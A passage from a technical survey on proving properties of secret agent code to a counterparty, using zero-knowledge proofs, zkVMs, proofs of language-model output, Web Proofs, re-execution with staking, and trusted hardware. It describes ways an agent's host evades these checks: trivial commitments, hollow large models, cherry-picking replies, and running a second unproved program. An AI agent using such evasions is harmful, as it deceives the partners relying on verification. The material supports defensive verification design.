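A solver can establish deeper properties than a taint analysis can. In the earlier example, A's program pays someone (*p*) exactly when the recipient is on the approved list (*l*), and B wants to rule out payments to anyone else.

To prove that this bad case is impossible, A can use resolution. This method works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must be true. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its opposite, resolution removes that pair and joins what is left. A's program gives the clause "not *p*, or *l*", and the bad case gives the clauses "*p*" and "not *l*". Two steps lead to a contradiction:

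1. "Not *p*, or *l*" and "*p*" give "*l*".
2. "*l*" and "not *l*" leave nothing, which is a contradiction.

*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes ZKUNSAT, a system that checks a resolution proof without revealing it. It turns each clause into a polynomial. If 5 stands for "*l*" and 8 for "not *p*", the clause "*l*" becomes *X* − 5, and "not *p*, or *l*" becomes (*X* − 8)(*X* − 5). The first clause implies the second, and its polynomial divides the second's. Every resolution step becomes a few such multiplications, which B can test at a random point without seeing the clauses. The protocol also ensures that each step uses only clauses A has already established.

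B learns only the length of the proof (the number of clauses) and its width (the largest number of alternatives in a clause). Revealing the width makes the check much faster. For a proof with 3,000 steps and about 33,000 possible alternatives, the check took over 80 seconds with the width hidden and 20 seconds when a width of 400 was revealed.

Luo and colleagues tested ZKUNSAT on safety proofs for Linux and Windows device drivers, and each check took under five minutes. Checks for programs with floating-point arithmetic took from 173 seconds to about three hours. One proof with 600,000 steps and a width of 1,047 ran out of memory on a machine with 64 GB. Most practical proofs seem to be smaller. In a random sample of 814 tasks from a software verification competition, 804 had proofs within the range the system had handled.

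These results fall short of a check on hidden code in two ways. ZKUNSAT is interactive, so A has to repeat the check for each partner. More importantly, the formulas in the tests were public, and only the analyst's proof that they were safe was secret. The protocol also works with a secret formula, but, like private SAT solving, it does not show that the formula describes A's program. Luo and colleagues place that task outside the scope of their work.

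The gap is easier to close when the hidden code has a very simple form. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) presents Crêpe, a system for regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. A network filter might use such patterns to recognise attacks, and its owner may want to keep them secret. Crêpe lets the owner prove that two patterns are equivalent while hiding the patterns and the proof.

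### Model checking without revealing the model

The driver tests covered each loop only up to a fixed number of rounds (between 6 and 26). An agent may run indefinitely, and B may want to know that the agent will never get stuck waiting for a reply. Model checking can establish properties like this. It treats the program as a set of states with steps between them, and checks every endless path through those states.

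The method of Berrang and colleagues proves nearly the same claim as the one at the start of this topic, but adds a certificate. A publishes a commitment to the system and a certificate, and proves that it knows a system that matches the commitment and for which the certificate is valid. The certificate contains a ranking function, which gives every state a number. If the number falls with every step taken while waiting and can't go below zero, no wait can last forever.

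Take an agent with three states. It makes an offer and waits for a reply (first wait), may send a reminder and wait again (second wait), and then finishes the deal (done). A publishes a rank of 2 for the first wait, 1 for the second wait and 0 for done. Nine steps are conceivable:

| From | To first wait | To second wait | To done |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wait (rank 2) | Step 1, forbidden | Step 2 | Step 3 |
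| Second wait (rank 1) | Step 4, forbidden | Step 5, forbidden | Step 6 |
| Done (rank 0) | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 9 |

Steps 1, 4 and 5 are forbidden because they start in a waiting state and don't lower the rank. Step 7 is allowed even though it raises the rank, because the agent isn't waiting when it takes that step. It may start a new deal at any time.

The states, the ranks, the property and the list of forbidden steps are all public. A keeps secret which states the agent can start in and which steps it can take. Say the agent can take steps 2, 3, 6 and 7. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

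1. A constructs a polynomial that equals 1 at the points 2, 3, 6 and 7 and 0 at the other five points. A publishes a commitment to it.
2. B works out from the ranks that the polynomial must be 0 at 1, 4 and 5. This is true exactly when (*X* − 1)(*X* − 4)(*X* − 5) divides it.
3. A proves in zero knowledge that the division leaves no remainder, and B checks the proof.

If the agent could remain in its second wait, the polynomial would equal 1 at point 5. The division would then leave a remainder, so A could not produce the proof.

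A could cheat by committing to a polynomial that is 0 everywhere, which describes an agent that never takes any step and so never waits forever. The proof would be valid but useless to B, who needs separate evidence that the committed steps are the ones A's agent actually takes.

A also can't always supply a certificate for a good system, so B should treat a missing proof as a lack of evidence, not as proof of a fault.

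#### Large systems

Listing every conceivable step is slow because the number of steps grows with the square of the number of states. A system with 4,096 states has nearly 17 million conceivable steps. Berrang and colleagues therefore developed a second method for programs made up of rules, such as "if the delay is above 0, reduce it by 1". They call the first method explicit and the second symbolic.

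The symbolic method proves that the ranking condition holds for all possible values of the variables. Let *d* be the delay before a step and *d*′ the delay after it, and let the rank equal the delay. The secret rule gives the inequality *d*′ − *d* ≤ −1. If the rank failed to fall, then *d* − *d*′ ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so the rule satisfies the ranking condition for every value of the delay.

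In general, A has to multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers before adding them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that multipliers producing a contradiction exist whenever the inequalities contradict each other. These multipliers may be fractions or very large numbers, but the system accepts only whole numbers up to a limit, so it can miss some valid proofs. A finds the multipliers with an ordinary solver and proves in zero knowledge that they produce a contradiction, without revealing the multipliers or the rule.

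A program can require thousands of these small proofs, so A combines them into one by multiplying the equations in each proof by a different power of a random number and adding the results. When A then multiplies the combined quantities together, some of the products mix data from two different proofs. A has to commit to these mixed terms, and nothing forces A to compute them honestly. With the powers 0, 1 and 2, for example, the genuine term from the second proof has power 1 + 1 = 2, and so does the mixed term from the first and third proofs (0 + 2 = 2). A could therefore use a false mixed term to cancel an error in the second proof. The powers 0, 1 and 3 prevent this because no genuine term has the same power as a mixed one. Berrang and colleagues choose all their powers this way.

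They tested both methods on a connection handshake, on DHCP (the protocol by which a device requests a network address) and on a scheduler that gives several processes turns. All the tests ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory. "Listing" is the time needed to list the forbidden steps:

| System | States | Explicit: listing | Explicit: proving | Explicit: checking | Symbolic: proving | Symbolic: checking |
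|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | about 390 | 14 s | 2 s | 0.16 s | 1 min | 10 s |
| DHCP, small | about 3,600 | 31 min | 1 min | 38 s | 25 min | 3 min |
| DHCP, large | about 2 million | not run | not run | not run | 25 min | 3 min |
| Scheduler, 4 processes | about 320 | 1 min | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 68 min | 8 min |
| Scheduler, 5 processes | about 1,200 | 33 min | 12 s | 3 s | out of memory | not run |

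Within a two-hour limit, the explicit method handled up to about 2¹² states and the symbolic method about 2²¹. The large DHCP system took no longer than the small one because it has the same rules with longer delays. The scheduler was much harder for the symbolic method because five processes required over 38,000 small proofs.

For either method, A has to describe its agent as a list of steps or as rules with linear inequalities instead of ordinary source code, and the commitment covers that description. Short protocols for negotiation or payment may fit this form, but a large language model does not. If an agent relies on one, these methods could check only the control program around it.

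### Certificates for single actions

B may not need to know anything about A's code in general if it can check each action before accepting it. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an agent attach to an action, such as a payment, a proof that the action complies with an agreed policy. He presents this as a cryptographic counterpart to proof-carrying code.

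His method translates a policy into a polynomial that equals 0 if the policy is satisfied and is positive otherwise. An equation becomes the square of the difference between its two sides. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of numbers that can't be negative is 0 only if all of them are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is 0. For example, the policy "the payee is account 3 or account 7, and the amount matches the invoice" becomes

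(payee − 3)² × (payee − 7)² + (amount − invoice)².

A payment of £40 to account 7 for an invoice of £40 gives 0. If the amount were £45, the result would be 25, and if the payee were account 5, it would be 16.

The method can also express computations that refer back to earlier steps. A certificate for 2² = 4 lists 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, and each line after the first points to the line it follows from. A certificate with only the last line fails, even though that line is true, because it omits the steps that prove it.

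The complete certificate contains the proof and identifies the policy, the action, the public data, and the key and settings for checking the proof. The recipient rejects the action if the proof fails. Because the certificate concerns the action, B doesn't need to know which program chose it, and that program could be a language model. But B learns nothing about what A will do next. The certificate is also of little use if B can see all the relevant facts, as in the invoice example, because B can check the policy directly. It is useful when the policy depends on something private, such as the remaining budget of A's owner, but B then needs a reason to believe that the private figure is genuine, such as a bank's signature on it.

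Gabbay's paper is a proposal and includes no working system or timings. He says a version suitable for real proof systems is in progress. The remaining tasks he lists include a compiler that B can trust and measurements of proving time.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes ZKMLOps, working software for the narrower purpose of auditing AI systems. The framework organises the steps of a zero-knowledge audit and can work with different proof systems. Its design allows for audits of training data, the training process and a model in use, but the researchers tested only audits showing that a committed model produced a given output. Such an audit covers one run of the model, not its general behaviour.

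Proving one output of a model with 110 parameters took 0.6 seconds, about 100,000 times as long as computing it. Image-recognition models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters each took about 7.8 seconds. The researchers explain that the software padded all five of these models' circuits to the same size, so the times show little about how proving time grows with model size. The framework could in principle run a validator that examines the model itself, but someone would first have to write that validator as a circuit.

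### What the public information gives away

A zero-knowledge proof hides A's code, but B still sees the property and any certificate that A publishes, which together can reveal a lot about the code. In the three-state example, suppose B knows that the agent can start in any state and always has at least one possible next step. That leaves 343 possible agents. Learning that the agent never waits forever reduces these to 35. The published ranks reduce them to 21, because they also show that the agent never goes from its second wait back to its first. B can then tell that the second wait always ends the deal, which B didn't need to know.

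The handshake that Berrang and colleagues tested has the same problem on a larger scale. In their worked version, the rank during a wait is

513 − 256 × (retries so far) + (remaining delay).

Each retry lowers the rank by 256, and the new delay adds back no more than 255, so the rank always falls. But anyone who reads the formula and its conditions can work out that the program makes at most three attempts and never sets a delay above 255. If A's patience in a negotiation is a secret, a certificate like this would reveal it.

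The property can reveal a secret even without a certificate. If A proves that it never pays when the threatened damage is below £1 million, everyone learns that larger threats might work. If A instead proved a weaker property, such as never paying when the damage is below £100,000, B would learn only that the threshold is at least that high. A could also commit to its threshold and prove that its code uses that threshold. This would keep the number secret, but B couldn't tell whether it was £1 or £1 million.

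If A refuses a question that comes too close to its threshold, the refusal may itself reveal information. For example, if A proves that it ignores threats below £400,000 but declines to prove the same for £500,000, B can guess where the threshold lies.

A can reduce the leak by keeping the certificate secret as well. ZKUNSAT hides the resolution proof except for its length and width. The explicit method of Berrang and colleagues cannot hide its certificate, because B needs the ranks to work out which steps to rule out. A general-purpose proof system could include the ranks among A's secrets and prove that they satisfy the rules, but A would have to do more computing. Berrang and colleagues leave the user to choose a property and certificate that don't reveal too much, and describe finding a systematic way to do this as an open problem.

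## Showing that the checked code is the code that runs

Neither the signed-verdict protocol nor a proof that hidden code passes a public check stops A from running different code afterwards, a gap bryjnar concedes in a footnote. A can close this gap with a proof of execution, which shows that the committed program produces a particular output from a particular input.

### One commitment for the check and for every action

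The check and A's later actions must refer to the same commitment. As before, *s* is A's code, *r* is the random number in the commitment, and *V* is the public validator. The messages are as follows.

1. A publishes *c* = Com(*s*; *r*).
2. A proves in zero knowledge that the code behind *c* passes *V*. B checks this proof once.
3. B sends A a request *x*, which includes a fresh random number.
4. A runs *s* on *x* and gets the output *y*. A sends B *y* and a proof that it knows some *s* and *r* such that Com(*s*; *r*) = *c* and *s* produces *y* from *x*.
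5. B checks this proof against the same *c* and acts on *y* only if the proof is valid.

A can know only one program that matches *c*, so the program that passed the check is also the one that gives *y*. If A secretly runs a different program, it can prove an output only when the committed program would have given the same output, in which case the swap does B no harm. The fresh number stops A from replaying its answer to an earlier request. If the program makes random choices, it should derive them from B's number and a secret seed that A committed to beforehand. Otherwise A could run the program many times and send the result it liked best.

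For example, suppose A sells data using a pricing program that consists of only two secret numbers, a fixed fee of £3 and a price of £2 per item. A commits to each number with the Pedersen commitments used earlier, where Com(*s*; *r*) is the remainder when 2ˢ × 13ʳ is divided by 23. With random numbers 4 and 5, the commitment to the fee is 6 and the commitment to the item price is 16. For the check, A could now prove, using binary digits as before, that the item price is at most £7.

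Later, B asks for the price of two items, and A answers £7. Multiplying Pedersen commitments adds the numbers inside them, so B can compute a commitment to the correct answer without knowing the fee or the item price. This commitment is 6 × 16² = 1536, which leaves a remainder of 18. A sends the random number for this combined commitment, which is 4 + 2 × 5 = 14, or 3 after subtracting a full cycle of 11. B confirms that 2⁷ × 13³ also leaves 18 and accepts the price. To charge £8 instead, A would need a number *e* for which 2⁸ × 13ᵉ leaves 18. Here *e* = 6 works, but with numbers of realistic size A could not find one.

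The example also shows a limit on secrecy. If B then asks for the price of three items and hears £9, B can work out both of A's numbers.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI can serve each other, treats the gap in bryjnar's footnote as a fundamental problem for zero-knowledge proofs. It argues that such a proof covers a static piece of code, and therefore gives B no assurance that the agent it is dealing with runs that code. This is true of the proof in step 2 alone, but not of zero-knowledge proofs in general, because the proof in step 4 links the checked code to the agent's actions. The survey itself describes step 4 in its chapter on AI models, where the owner commits to a model's weights and then proves that each output came from them. The remaining objection is the amount of computation, because A proves the property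 once but has to prove every action. The survey's own solution, attestation by a trusted chip, links the code to its outputs with far less computation, but requires B to trust the chip.

The two proofs must also concern exactly the same object. This is easy to get wrong because a validator may read source code while the computer runs a compiled binary. If A commits to the source for the check and to the binary for the actions, B needs a third proof that a public compiler turns the source into the binary. A has to produce this proof only once per version. Alternatively, the validator can read the binary.

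### Proving that an ordinary program ran

A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) is a proof system built around a simple processor. Its designers write the equations for each of the processor's instructions once, and programmers can then prove the execution of any program compiled for that processor. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use a zkVM to give agents an identity based on their code. They describe it as five algorithms:

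1. Setup produces the public parameters, including the maximum number of steps a program may take.
2. A second algorithm produces a commitment to the program.
3. A compiler turns the program's instructions into templates for equations and records where the inputs and outputs go.
4. The prover runs the program, writes down the state of the machine after every step, fills in the templates with these states, and computes the proof.
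5. The verifier takes the commitment, the public input, the output and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

The list of states in the fourth algorithm is the execution trace. Suppose A's agent is buying a laptop, a task Lin and colleagues discuss. The program buys if the price is within a secret budget of £900, and the merchant asks for £850.

| Step | Instruction | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
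| 1 | Load the budget | 900 |
| 2 | Subtract the price | 50 |
| 3 | Output "buy" if the value is 0 or more, otherwise "decline" | buy |

The equations require each row to follow from the previous one by the instruction in the committed program. If A's program would have declined, no correct trace ends in "buy". The merchant sees the price, the output and the proof, and learns only that the budget is at least £850.

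In Binding Agent ID, the program commitment is the agent's identifier. Agents usually identify themselves by signing messages with a secret key, but a signature proves only that the signer has the key. Someone with the key could load it into a different program without anyone noticing. Because the identifier in Binding Agent ID depends on the code, a changed program has a different identifier and can't produce valid proofs under the old one. The system also records on a blockchain which person or firm is responsible for the agent, checks the operator's biometric data before the agent acts, and has the agent present a credential stating what its owner allows it to do. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that verification takes milliseconds.

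Any change to the code, even a bug fix, changes the identifier, so A has to repeat the check on the new version before B can rely on it. The commitment must also include a random number, or a competitor could find the budget by trying every value.

Generating a proof is slow. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of general-purpose proof systems at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the computation needed to run the program. At that rate, a program that runs for a millisecond would take between 100 seconds and about 17 minutes to prove. This overhead is tolerable for a short payment rule, which runs in much less than a millisecond, but it rules out proving a language model's execution in the same way.

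### Proving the output of a language model

For a neural network, the secret part of the program is usually the weights. The owner publishes the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) and a commitment to the weights, and proves that this architecture with those weights turns the prompt *x* into the reply *y*. Because the computation has a regular structure, designers can base the proof on that structure instead of proving the computation one processor instruction at a time.

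Because a layer mostly multiplies and adds, a claim about a layer is largely a claim about long sums. The sumcheck protocol lets B test such a claim without adding up the terms. Take the function *h*(*a*, *b*) = 1 + 2*a* + 3*ab*. A claims that its values for the four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 11. (They are 1, 1, 3 and 6.)

1. A adds up the values over *b* but leaves *a* open, which gives 2 + 7*a*, and sends this formula. B puts in 0 and 1 and confirms that 2 + 9 = 11.
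2. B picks a random value for *a*, say 5. The formula gives 37. A now has to send *h*(5, *b*), which is 11 + 15*b*. B confirms that 11 + 26 = 37.
3. B picks a random value for *b*, say 4. The second formula gives 71, and B confirms that *h*(5, 4) = 71.

If A had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false formula almost certainly gives a false value at the point B picks. A then has to send another false formula that matches that value, and B discovers the error in the final step. With 20 variables, the sum has about a million terms but the protocol has 20 rounds. In a real system, the formulas contain masked values, and A opens a commitment at B's random point so B can do the last step without seeing the weights.

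*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains how recent systems apply this to a whole model. These systems start from the reply and turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until the only claims left are about the prompt and the committed weights.

Functions such as softmax don't reduce to sums and products, so A instead proves that each of their input-output pairs appears in a public table. A table covering every 64-bit input would be too large to build, so Jolt Atlas splits many such functions into pieces that each handle 8 bits and need only 256 entries.

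An early system, zkLLM, combined table lookups with a special protocol for the attention part of a language model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that it could prove an output of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of about 200 kilobytes. zkLLM handles only language models, and other fast systems were equally specialised. General-purpose systems were much slower, and *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports that one could take hundreds of hours to prove a single run of Llama2-7B. The ZKTorch system aims to be both fast and general. It breaks a model into a small set of basic operations, each with its own efficient proof, and merges the resulting proofs into one. It supports 61 types of layer, enough for every model in a standard industry benchmark for smaller devices, and proves up to six times as fast as a general-purpose framework.

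*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a system designed for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Multiplying a 64 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 1.07 billion multiplications, and a naive proof has an equation for each. Wang's method combines the entries with powers of a random number and tests the whole product at once, which takes on the order of 17 million equations. The part of the proof that concerns the weights can be reused for later prompts. The final proof is the same size regardless of the size of the model.

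### What the proofs cost

Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, a system for proving the outputs of GPT-2, on a machine with 192 processor cores and 755 GB of memory. Producing a proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds. Generating the response itself took 94.55 milliseconds on the same machine, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. (Gong and colleagues quote about 25 seconds for zkGPT. The difference may come from the length of the text and the hardware.)

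More processors don't help much, because the cores spend their time waiting for data from memory. zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads. The amount of memory needed is also a problem, since peak use rose from 240.5 GB for 64 tokens to 532.4 GB for 256.

zkComposer divides the model into blocks of layers and proves each block separately. A could cheat at the joins by ending one block with some set of numbers and starting the next with another. To prevent this, A makes a single commitment to the numbers at each join and uses it in the proofs on both sides, which is the same device that ties A's code check to its actions. All the blocks can then be proved at the same time. On GPT-2, this was up to 4.83 times as fast as zkGPT, or up to 6.84 times when Sanjaya and colleagues also divided the text. If the larger factor applied to the 64-token run, the proof would take about 22 seconds,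 still more than 200 times as long as generating the response. Proving the blocks one after another saves no time but cuts peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

Jolt Atlas needs much less hardware. Benno and colleagues proved an output of GPT-2 in about 38 seconds on a MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory. They also tested nanoGPT, a tiny model, and compared their time with the published time for EZKL, a widely used general tool.

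| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Language model | 13 billion | under 15 min |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 125 million | 147.7 s |
| Jolt Atlas | GPT-2 | 125 million | about 38 s |
| Jolt Atlas | nanoGPT | 0.25 million | about 14 s |
| EZKL | nanoGPT | 0.25 million | 237 s |

These times were measured on different machines, with different texts and approximations, so they show only the general scale. GPT-2 is 500 times the size of nanoGPT but took Jolt Atlas less than three times as long, which suggests that neither time is a good guide to how long a much larger model would take.

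An agent that reasons before it acts produces far more than 64 tokens. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, 1,000 tokens would take about 38 minutes at zkGPT's measured speed. GPT-2 is also very weak by 2026 standards. Allen and colleagues judge that proofs for realistic language models are becoming more practical but still at an early stage.

Some of the speed comes from changing the model. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so designers round the weights and intermediate values. For some functions, Jolt Atlas also divides the input by 4 to keep the tables small, and doesn't correct for this afterwards. Where the original model would compute tanh(4), which is 0.999, the altered one computes tanh(1), which is 0.76. Benno and colleagues consider the resulting errors acceptable for most tasks. B needs the validator to have examined the altered model, because that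 is the model whose outputs A can prove.

### Large models that do little work

Gong and colleagues point out that a valid proof shows only that some set of hidden weights, fixed by the commitment, leads from the prompt to the reply under the declared architecture. It does not show how much computation was needed. They show that a provider can choose weights that fit a large model's architecture but make the model do no more than a much smaller one would. The provider can then run the small model, charge for the large one, and still produce valid proofs. This does not break the proof system, because the output does follow from the committed weights.

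This matters if B takes a model's declared size as a sign of its quality. It matters much less if B's validator tested the committed weights for the property B cares about, since the outputs still come from the weights that passed. If A claims to use a model whose weights are public, B can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with A's.

### Memory, tools and remote models

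A proof of execution does not show whether the program's private inputs are true. In the laptop example, A could enter a false budget of £1 million and still produce a valid proof, so a bank needs to sign the budget, as with Gabbay's certificates.

An agent's memory is also an input. A could delete an inconvenient promise from the agent's notes before the next run. To prevent this, the program can output a commitment to its updated memory along with each action, and the next proof must show that the run started from that memory. A could still keep two versions of the memory and show each to a different partner, unless it has to publish every commitment in one public log.

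Many agents are short programs that send prompts to a language model on another company's servers and call other online services. A can't prove how a remote model computed its reply, because A has neither the model's weights nor the intermediate values. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several kinds of evidence. Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its components and the kind of proof B should expect for each. A component that runs on A's own computer might come with a zero-knowledge proof, and a reply from a remote service might come with a Web Proof.

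A Web Proof shows that a website really sent a given reply. Ordinary encrypted web traffic does not show this to outsiders, because the website doesn't sign what it sends. It protects the data with a session key that it shares with its visitor, so A could use the key to forge a reply. Allen and colleagues describe how a third participant, called a notary here, prevents forgery:

1. A and the notary jointly set up the connection to the website, so that each holds only part of the session key.
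2. A sends its request with the notary's help and receives the encrypted reply.
3. A commits to the encrypted reply while it still lacks the full key and so can't forge one.
4. A obtains the rest of the key, decrypts the reply, and proves in zero knowledge whatever B needs to know about it.

The notary never sees the plain text, so A can keep its prompts and passwords secret. B can act as the notary itself instead of trusting someone else to do it. In a simpler version, the notary only forwards the encrypted traffic, but an attacker who can redirect internet traffic could defeat this setup.

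Grigor and colleagues found that calls with Web Proofs typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. The overhead depends on the length of the messages, not the size of the model that wrote them, which is why it is so much smaller than zkGPT's factor of 1,560. They also built a trading agent that uses Web Proofs for some calls and a trusted hardware proxy for others, such as requests for public price data.

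Web Proofs require fewer resources but give a weaker guarantee. A Web Proof shows that the model company's server sent this reply, but B has to trust the company to have run the model it advertises. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified and do not collude with the agent's host. They also accept that the host, here A, can delay or suppress outputs. A could therefore ask the remote model the same question ten times and show B only the most convenient reply, with a valid proof.

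### A second program

Even proofs for every action B sees can't show that A has no other program. Suppose A's committed program negotiates an exclusive licence with B, promises not to sell the same data to anyone else, and never does. A can still run a second program, on another computer, that sells the data to C. The first program's proofs remain valid because they cover only its own outputs.

B can still make sure that certain actions have no effect without a proof. For example, A could put its money into an account controlled by a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, which pays out only if a request comes with a valid proof under *c*. No other program A runs could then withdraw that money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rules could likewise count a move only if it comes with a proof that the committed program chose it. This removes the undetectable deviations that, as Duclaux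 and colleagues showed, destroy the benefit of showing code. But in most dealings A can act in many ways, and only some of them require such a proof.

### Running the program again

A re-executing party can check an output with less computation by running the committed program on the same input and comparing the result with A's. This takes about as much computation as the original run, which is roughly a thousandth of what zkGPT's proof takes. The party must be able to open the commitment to confirm that it has the right program.

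If the two results differ, something has to determine which is correct. In systems used for blockchains, a smart contract does this without repeating the whole computation. In the procedure Allen and colleagues describe, A and the challenger each commit to the state of the computer after every step. Suppose the computation has eight steps, and they agree on the starting state but not on the final one.

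1. The contract asks both for the state after step 4. They agree, so the error comes later.
2. It asks for the state after step 6. They disagree, so the error is in step 5 or 6.
3. It asks for the state after step 5. They disagree again, so the dispute is about step 5 alone.

The contract carries out step 5 itself and penalises whoever was wrong. Each question halves the range, so a million-step computation needs only about 20 questions. Arbitrum and Optimism, two large systems that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, settle disputes this way.

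Language models are harder to check because two machines running the same model correctly may get slightly different results. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps only three digits, then (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, since each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. Graphics processors add up thousands of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and that order varies between types of processor and sometimes between runs. A check that requires identical results would therefore flag honest agents as cheating.

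Allen and colleagues describe two ways round this. Verde fixes the order of the operations, so that different machines get identical results. TAO lets each machine work at full speed and accepts small differences, within limits based on how much the results of each type of operation vary across hardware when nobody cheats. In a dispute, TAO narrows the disagreement to one operation and settles it using mathematical bounds on rounding errors or a committee that repeats the operation. But if a model gives "accept" and "reject" almost the same score, A may be able to turn one into the other with a difference that TAO permits.

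A third approach checks only a small part of each run. A commits to every intermediate value in the network. B then picks one output value at random and follows a path back through the layers, checking the values and weights along the way. The method adds only milliseconds to A's work. Allen and colleagues say it can detect when a provider has substituted a different model, but researchers have not yet shown that it is secure against a provider who fabricates the intermediate values. Each check also reveals some of the weights to B.

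Other agents can benefit from a check only if they can find the result. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines public registries for agents' identities, descriptions and reputations. A could publish its commitment in such a registry, and a re-executing party could add its findings. Allen and colleagues observe that putting a claim on a blockchain makes it permanent and visible but not accurate. Reputations also take time to build, which favours established agents. They may be slow to reflect harm that is hard to trace, such as leaking private data.

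### When cheating does not pay

Re-executing every output would double the cost of running the agent. Checking a random sample is cheaper, provided that A has something to lose. Suppose A deposits a stake *S*, and a re-executing party checks each output with probability *p* and always recognises a false one. If A cheats and escapes, it gains *g*. If A is caught, it gains nothing and loses the stake. On average, cheating once earns A

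(1 − *p*)*g* − *pS*,

so it does not pay when

(1 − *p*)*g* < *pS*.

With *p* = 0.05 and *g* = 1, this becomes 0.95 < 0.05*S*, so the stake has to be above 19. It would have to be above 4 if the checks covered 20% of outputs, and above 99 if they covered 1%.

The same threshold holds if A keeps cheating until it is caught. On average, A succeeds (1 − *p*)/*p* times before it is caught, which is 19 times when *p* = 0.05, and then loses the stake. A profits on average only if the stake is below 19.

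The threshold is too low if A can cheat many partners before the first check finishes. Suppose 5% of deals are checked and A cheats in 100 deals at once, each worth 1. On average it gets away with 95 of them, and although it will almost certainly lose its stake, it can lose it only once. The stake would have to be about 96 to deter this, so it should be based on everything A could gain before a check catches it. A single large deal is also difficult, because at the same rate of checking it would take a stake of over £19 million to deter a £1 million fraud.

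The calculation also assumes that checks always work. If a re-executing party recognises only half of the false outputs it checks, the effective probability falls to 0.025, and the stake has to exceed 39. A also must not know in advance which outputs the party will check, so A should sign each output before the random selection.

### Checking without showing the code

Re-execution exposes an agent's secrets, because whoever repeats the computation has to see the code. A may be willing to show it to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but then B has to trust the auditor, and so does A, because the auditor could sell A's payment threshold. A can't use open systems in which anyone may challenge an output, because they would make the code available to everyone. Verde, for instance, assumes that its referees hold the whole program.

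A can keep the code secret by answering the random checks with zero-knowledge proofs. Gong and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for language models, in which the provider replies at once and produces a proof later only if an auditor selects that reply. Applied to A and B, it would work like this:

1. A publishes the commitment *c*, proves that the code passes the validator, and deposits a stake.
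2. A signs and sends each output immediately, without a proof.
3. B selects 5% of the outputs at random after receiving them.
4. For each selected output, A has to produce a proof of execution under *c* by a deadline. If it fails, it loses the stake.

At zkGPT's measured overhead, the average proving work falls from about 1,560 times the work of generating the output to about 78 times. A can also act without waiting for a proof. However, B can no longer be certain of each output and has to rely on the deposit being large enough. The deadline has to allow for slow proofs and ordinary breakdowns, or A could lose its deposit because of a power cut.

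## What trusted hardware guarantees and what it asks the parties to trust

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets A and B check hidden code with ordinary software at nearly ordinary speed. Allen and colleagues report that a language model with 8 billion parameters runs less than 7% slower in Nvidia's TEE, and that the difference almost disappears for a model with 70 billion. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and zero-knowledge proofs make language models hundreds or thousands of times slower. But with a TEE, both parties have to trust the chip, its maker and anyone who can physically reach it.

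### From loading the program to the verdict

A check of A's hidden code inside a TEE goes as follows.

1. A and B agree on a checking program that both can read, and each computes its hash.
2. The host, who owns the machine, loads the program into the TEE. The chip computes the hash of what it has loaded. This value is the measurement.
3. The program creates a key pair of its own. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the program's public key, and fresh random numbers from A and B.
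4. A and B check the chip's signature and compare the measurement with the hash they computed.
5. A encrypts its code with the program's public key and sends it. If B's validator is secret, B sends it in the same way.
6. The program runs the validator on the code, signs the verdict with its own key, and outputs nothing else.

A and B accept the report because the key that signs it is part of a chain of keys leading back to the chip's manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The random numbers stop the host from replaying an old report. The host carries all the messages but cannot read them. Changing even one instruction in the program would change its measurement.

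If the validator is part of the agreed program, A can read the test before sending any code. If B wants to hide the validator, the agreed program can be a small one that runs whatever validator B sends and outputs only pass or fail. A then knows that B will learn one bit about the code, but not what the validator tests, as in the signed-verdict protocol.

### Sealed environments and the problem of the keys

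The idea of a sealed place where one party's software inspects another's secrets is older than most of the trusted hardware. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of software copies of human minds. Such a mind can make a short-lived copy of itself, called a "spur", for a single task. In a "spur safe", the spur examines confidential material and can send out only a very short report.

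A reader of bryjnar's post on the signed-verdict protocol described a version for two agents. Each agent puts a copy of itself and its source code into the sealed environment, and each copy studies the other agent's code for a few hours. The environment then deletes everything except one report from each copy to its owner, which can be "enter the contract", "do not enter" or "maybe". Each report conveys at most about 1.6 bits, but the copies can look at anything, so B's copy could use its report to reveal something about A's payment threshold.

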